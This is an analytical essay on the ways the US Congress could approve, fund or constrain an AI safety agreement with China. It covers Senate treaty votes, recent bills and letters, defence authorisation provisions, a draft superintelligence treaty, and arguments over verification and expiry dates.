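Republican presidents have won Senate approval for arms treaties more easily than Democratic presidents have. The Senate approved Ronald Reagan's INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5 and George W. Bush's 2002 treaty with Russia by 95 to 0. Democrats mostly favoured arms control, and few Republicans wanted to defeat their own president. Donald Trump may therefore be better placed than a Democratic successor to win 67 votes for an AI treaty, but the Senate can't consider one until a president submits it.

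Trump has shown little interest in submitting treaties to the Senate. In August 2026 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaties* page listed one treaty for the Congress that began in January 2025, an agreement with the United Arab Emirates on help in criminal cases. The last action on it was on 14 January 2025, six days before Trump took office, so he had apparently submitted none in his second term. The Heritage Foundation's *Treaties in the Age of Donald Trump* counted six treaties from early in his first term. These were modest, and included two boundary treaties with Pacific island states and one on books for blind people.

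The Senate still approves some treaties by wide margins. It consented to Finland and Sweden joining NATO by 95 votes to 1 in 2022, and to a tax convention with Chile by 95 to 2 in 2023. But the Chilean convention had been pending for eleven years, partly because Senator Rand Paul objected that it might weaken financial privacy. One senator can delay a minor treaty for years when the leadership doesn't want to spend several days debating it.

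The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains that the Foreign Relations Committee may decline to act on a treaty, which then stays with the committee from one Congress to the next. Ordinary bills expire when a Congress ends. A treaty that Trump submitted in 2028 could therefore still be pending under his successor, who could ask the Senate to return it.

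Senators can also change a treaty's terms by simple majority. Suppose 51 of them attached a reservation requiring American inspectors to visit Chinese data centres. The treaty might then get the 67 votes it needs, but it could not take effect until Beijing accepted the new condition.

### What members of Congress have said

Members of both parties have supported talking to China about AI. After the May 2026 summit, Semafor asked several senators about the planned talks and found that opinion did not split neatly along party lines. James Lankford, a Republican from Oklahoma, backed the administration and wanted "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, was wary because he doubted China was trustworthy and expected the talks to lead to intellectual property theft.

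By September, some Democrats were asking for more than talks. Seventeen senators, led by Chris Van Hollen, urged Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with China on developing, testing and using the most advanced models. They wanted "technological verification of any agreed upon terms", according to *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, a Democratic press release from the Senate Commerce Committee. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reported that they also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development and cited American and Soviet nuclear agreements as a precedent. A group of House Democrats had called for sustained talks a few days earlier.

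The Van Hollen letter is the clearest sign of support for an agreement in Congress, but its signatories include no Republicans and are 50 votes short of the 67 needed for a treaty in the Senate. They also did not specify a treaty. Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, asked for progress towards one in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks*. He wants it to ban superintelligence, which he defines as an artificial mind smarter than any human and able to operate beyond human control.

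Many of the same people want to be tougher on China. Elizabeth Warren signed Van Hollen's letter, and on the day the senators sent it she joined Kim and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, at a news conference to demand tighter controls on chips. Before the May summit, Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Pete Ricketts, a Republican, led 16 senators from both parties in a resolution about the threat from China, according to *Senator Coons leads bipartisan group of senators highlighting Chinese threat* (2026), from Coons's office. Senators can want both a safety agreement and a lead in chips without contradiction. But Beijing wants the chips, and it may see little point in accepting limits on its models if Congress has ruled out the main thing China would ask for in return.

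Only one bill appears to require the government to seek an AI agreement. On 3 September, Senator Sanders and Greg Casar, a House Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would direct the United States to pursue international agreements against superintelligence, according to Sanders's office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). MeriTalk reported that it would also ban superintelligent AI in the United States, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules existed, and create a cabinet-level agency to regulate the industry. Even if Congress passed it, a president could open negotiations and let them drag on. The executive branch would probably also argue that Congress can't tell a president what to negotiate.

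Nobody appears to have introduced a bill to block an AI agreement, but opponents could copy one on climate. The *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* would require a president to get the Senate's consent before rejoining the Paris Agreement and would restrict the use of funds. AIP's bill tracker (2026) lists 23 Republican co-sponsors and no Democratic ones. An AI version would make an agreement much harder to conclude but no harder for a later president to leave.

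### Approval by both houses

In the new Senate, 56 Democrats and four Republicans would provide the 60 votes usually needed to end debate on a joint resolution. Democrats will also control the House.

Richard Nixon used this route for an arms agreement with Moscow in 1972. He and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two texts on 26 May. Nixon sent the ABM Treaty, which had no expiry date, to the Senate for consent. The other, the Interim Agreement, froze for five years the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and on submarines. Nixon asked both houses to approve it because the 1961 arms control statute required either a treaty or legislation for a binding limit of that kind.

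The Interim Agreement was harder to defend because it let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600 land-based missile launchers while the United States kept 1,054. Nixon's officials argued that American missiles were more accurate and that many would carry several warheads. Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator, persuaded his colleagues to add a request to the resolution approving the agreement that any future treaty not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. Both houses then passed the resolution by large majorities. Nixon signed it on 30 September, and the agreement took effect three days later, a little over four months after the Moscow summit.

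Jackson's amendment did not change the Interim Agreement, but Congress used it to tell both governments what it would accept next. In 1974 Gerald Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings for the following treaty. In a resolution on AI incident reports, Congress could similarly ask that any later agreement include inspections.

Congress has approved an agreement with China in this way, but the process was much slower. Reagan's government signed an agreement on civil nuclear power with Beijing in July 1985, and Congress approved it by joint resolution that December. But the resolution blocked exports of nuclear equipment until the president certified, among other things, that there were effective arrangements to keep it in peaceful use. No president made the certifications until Bill Clinton in January 1998. An AI agreement could be held up in the same way if Congress approved it but made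 it depend on a finding about Chinese behaviour that no president was willing to sign.

Approval by both houses has a practical advantage over a treaty, because Congress can approve the agreement, change domestic law and authorise an office to carry it out in a single bill. A treaty can't provide money, and lawyers generally agree that it can't create crimes by itself. A president who had won 67 Senate votes for a treaty restricting AI companies would probably still need the House to pass an implementing law.

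Congress could also reduce the number of Republicans needed by passing a law in advance that guarantees a simple-majority vote on the finished text, as it has done for trade agreements. That law would itself need sixty Senate votes, but senators might find it easier to support a procedure than a deal.

### Defence bills

Members of Congress who would never vote for an agreement with China may still support an American law that requires the same conduct. The annual defence authorisation bill is the obvious place to put it. Congress has passed one every year since 1961, so the sponsors of a small provision don't need to find floor time or win a separate vote.

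Congress could adapt several existing proposals. Blumenthal, despite his doubts about China, and the Republican Josh Hawley want a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). In August, Republican Jon Husted and Democrat Mark Warner proposed that the government assess China's AI chips, data centres and models every year for three years, according to Prokerala's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). These bills will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and Democrats won Husted's seat in November, so new sponsors may have to revive some of them.

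| What Congress can do | Example | Possible use for an AI promise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declare a policy | 2024 provision on AI and nuclear weapons | Require a human decision before any major military operation | Courts are unlikely to enforce it |
| Set up and fund an office | Hawley and Blumenthal's evaluation programme (proposed) | Staff the incident channel | The president chooses who runs it |
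| Require reports | Husted and Warner's assessment of China's AI (proposed) | Tell Congress whether Beijing answered each test message | Late or thin reports carry little penalty |
| Forbid spending | Ban on paying for an unapproved exit from NATO | Stop officials from using money to close the channel | A president may call it interference in diplomacy |

These measures work best together. A president could leave the incident channel unstaffed if Congress only declared it important. But if Congress also named the responsible office, gave it a budget and required monthly tests, a president who lost interest would have to break the law openly or persuade Congress to change it. The law wouldn't make Chinese officials answer, but Congress would find out if they didn't.

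Using the defence bill doesn't guarantee success either. Many provisions last only one year, Congress normally provides funding in separate bills, and a few committee leaders decide what to include. As of September, Republicans had agreed to add two chip bills to the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, but Congress had postponed it until after the elections, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

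Tom Cotton's bill would require advanced chips to have a way to track their location. A House committee had approved a similar version 42–0, but an industry group whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google lobbied against adding Cotton's bill. Ricketts's bill would press allied countries to stop selling chipmaking equipment to adversaries.

The two chip bills would limit what a president could offer Beijing. Warren wants that limit because she thinks Congress should set AI export policy by legislation, not leave it to talks with China. But Cotton's bill might also make an agreement easier to verify, because officials who knew where the advanced chips were would have a better chance of spotting a large secret training project. Cotton proposed tracking to stop smuggling, not to support arms control, and he organised the 2015 letter warning Iran that the next president could revoke its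 nuclear deal. But a later president could use the same system to verify an agreement as well as to stop smuggling.

### Which AI laws could support a promise to China?

A president who promised China limits on what American companies train would probably need a new law. Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Some could support particular promises. A bill from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require companies to build in a "kill switch" that a human could activate, which would fit a promise to keep AI under human control. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, have proposed a broader law, the Frontier Act.

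Senate negotiators were also discussing a legal duty for AI developers to take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. The commerce secretary could ask a company to prove it was doing so, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Washington could block models it considered unsafe, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

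Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a more demanding law in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The largest AI companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators into their laboratories. The government could block risky training. A company with a much stronger new model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself.

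Amodei's law would fill several gaps. Evaluators inside the laboratories could tell the government about an accident that a company wanted to hide, so an American warning to Beijing would no longer depend on voluntary reports. The power to block training would let a president carry out a promise to limit it. China could also easily match a fixed waiting period by requiring the same number of days from its own companies.

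Such a law might not protect the promise from a new president. If it only allows the government to block a risky training run, a president who dislikes the agreement can choose never to block one. A requirement that companies wait 60 days would remain in force until Congress repealed it, although a president could still enforce it weakly. An agreement with China would therefore be more secure if it relied on the waiting period rather than the power to block training.

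Some senators also see durability as a reason to legislate. After the administration restricted access to Anthropic's models in June, a group of them argued in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, that evaluating advanced models needed a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework" in statute. They were concerned with American companies and their customers, but foreign governments could also read the rules.

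Beijing has given a reason to want such rules. In late August, Chinese state television published a post, widely taken to set out China's conditions for the September talks. It said the United States "must first prove that the rules are equally effective against its own companies", as quoted in the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The post was partly an attack on Anthropic and may have been a bargaining position. Still, an American law with outside audits would answer that demand better than the present system, in which the administration keeps its arrangements with companies secret.

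A federal law could also remove existing protections. The Senate draft would override state AI laws. Illinois will require independent audits of the most advanced models from January 2028, whoever is president. If Congress replaced that requirement with a federal power that the next administration didn't use, the US would have less reliable information to share with China.

### A draft treaty that would need all of this

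*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for the United States, China and any other country that joins. The treaty is meant to stop the development of superintelligence, perhaps for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. Its drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival.

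The draft limits training by the total number of arithmetic operations used, usually called FLOP. It would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so a company could not legally train a similar model from scratch.

Governments would find the existing AI chips, gather them in monitored facilities and check what their owners were using them for. They would also ban research that might lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. They would enforce the ban by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. An executive council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement.

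An American president could sign such an agreement but could not carry it out alone. The government would have to take control of private companies' chips, probably with compensation, and the Supreme Court stopped Harry Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. Researchers would surely argue that a ban on publishing or studying algorithms violated their freedom of speech. Approving the agreement as a treaty, by a two-thirds vote in the Senate, would not settle these problems, because Congress would still need to enact criminal penalties and fund inspections, and no treaty can override the Constitution's protection of speech.

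Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist, and they suggest reaching it in stages. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, was similarly cautious about September's talks. It said nobody should expect a treaty and proposed five smaller results:

- an emergency line for AI safety;
- a definition of a genuine security threat;
- a working group with a date for its next meeting;
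- a joint declaration that both countries should publish research on controlling AI;
- a statement by the two presidents about the danger of losing control.

The governments announced a channel for incidents and a date for further talks, but no public text contains the definition or the other commitments. None of the five commitments would have needed a vote in Congress.

### The case against a formal agreement

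Formal approval takes time, and AI changes quickly. The Senate took more than eight months after the signing to approve New START, although the United States and Russia had decades of experience with such treaties. In eight months, AI companies can release several new models.

A treaty's exact numerical limits would also become outdated. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a sixth every year, then after three years a company could use 10²⁴ operations to train a model that would have needed about 2 × 10²⁶ when the treaty was signed. The same limit would then allow much more capable AI. Scher and colleagues would therefore let the parties change the thresholds later, but some members of Congress would certainly object if a council that included China could tighten limits on American companies without another vote in Congress.

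Critics worry more about verification than delay. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks but advises Washington not to sign anything. R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that a formal agreement would hold back a country that obeyed it while the other cheated, and that nobody could tell a compliant research programme from one that broke the rules. It cites Japan, which left the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty system in the 1930s and built warships freely after its rivals had planned their fleets around the limits. It also cites the Soviet Union, which joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and secretly built a huge weapons programme.

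The Soviet example is serious because the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and other governments could not prove what the Soviets were doing. But it is weaker evidence that the convention itself disadvantaged the United States, since Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed. Under the naval treaty, other countries could count battleships and Japan had to give two years' notice, so they knew the limits were ending but had difficulty responding quickly enough.

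R Street is probably right about research, which a few people can do with little equipment. Very large training runs are easier to monitor because they need thousands of expensive chips and a lot of electricity. R Street's argument is therefore strongest against a research ban. It is weakest against an exchange of accident reports, because a country that sends honest reports gives up little even if the other cheats. Researchers at Brookings favour starting with such exchanges. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, they propose that the two countries regularly discuss how each finds and manages a specific danger, without treating the dialogue as a negotiation.

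A failed vote could also make a commitment less likely to survive a change of president. A new president can quietly continue an informal commitment, but if 40 senators have voted against it, their party's next presidential candidate may feel obliged to promise to end it.

### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

Governments sometimes accept terms for a few years that they would refuse permanently, as the coffee-growing countries did. Members of Congress may do the same, but choosing the expiry date is difficult.

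New START was due to expire on 5 February 2021, but the parties could extend it once, by up to five years, without another Senate vote. Trump's officials discussed a one-year extension with Russia in 2020 but did not reach an agreement. Joe Biden took office sixteen days before the deadline and quickly agreed with Vladimir Putin on the full five years. The extension clause kept the treaty in force, but the treaty might well have lapsed if Trump had won the 2020 election. It did not allow a second extension, and it expired in February 2026.

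An AI agreement could avoid expiring so close to an inauguration. If it ran until the middle of 2031, the president who takes office in January 2029 would have more than two years to see whether it was useful. It could also renew automatically unless one side gave notice, as the 1972 agreement on incidents at sea does. The agreement would then stay in place if a president did nothing, whereas a president had to act to keep New START in force.

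Scheduled reviews can keep an agreement's rules from becoming outdated. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, governments can speed up the phase-out of chemicals that the treaty already covers without ratifying a new text. An AI agreement could put the duty to report accidents in the main text and define a serious accident in an annex, which specialists from both countries would review every year. Congress would need to let an American agency update its rules in a similar way, or companies might still be following the old definition.

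Congress could also omit an expiry date from the US law implementing the agreement, so companies would keep reporting accidents to the US government while the two countries negotiated new terms.
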